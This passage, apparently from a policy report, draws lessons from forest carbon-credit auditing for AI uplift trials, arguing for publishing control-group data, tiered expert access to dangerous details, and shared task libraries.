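Missing data makes over-crediting harder to measure and explain. Swinfield and colleagues couldn't download the boundaries of any reference areas, so they reconstructed them from maps in project documents, sometimes tracing the outlines by hand. They succeeded for only 17 of the 44 projects. VM0048 should make this easier, because Verra plans to keep the final risk maps on its website.

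Certifiers can also require auditors to publish their checks. ICVCM's *M49_ART_TREES_v2.0_Removals_2026* (2026) approved one type of TREES credit, for carbon absorbed by forests, on the condition that each public audit report show how the auditor compared key figures with other credible sources. For AI, a similar rule could require a reviewer to compare the control group's score with scores from other studies of similar people and tasks.

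Publishing the data matters even more for AI than for forests. Satellites recorded forest loss whether or not project developers cooperated, so researchers could evaluate projects years later. No outsider keeps an equivalent record of an uplift trial, so if a company doesn't disclose what its control group used or how each person scored, others may never be able to reconstruct the result.

Much of this information is safe to publish even when the task is dangerous. A company could release the control group's tools, the time limit, how it recruited participants, and each participant's anonymous score without revealing how to make a virus. Outsiders could then recalculate the confidence intervals, check whether one exceptional participant accounted for the result, and judge whether the control group was fair. They would still need to see the dangerous details to check the task and the grading.

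Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access for those details, in which approved experts see more than the public does. Researchers could also have the right to publish written into their contracts, though a small research group that depends on a developer for access may not be able to insist on this. Anthropic promises to disclose when it has removed something from a public risk report and to try to give a brief reason. Readers will then know that something is missing, but they will need a reviewer with access to tell them whether it matters.

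A rigorous trial of a long task can also take months or years, and the model may be out of date before the results appear. Shared task libraries would save each team from designing a new test, and researchers could try out a task on AI agents before paying people to attempt it. The agents might reveal unclear instructions or an unintended shortcut, but they couldn't replace the control group, which is there to measure what people can do without AI.
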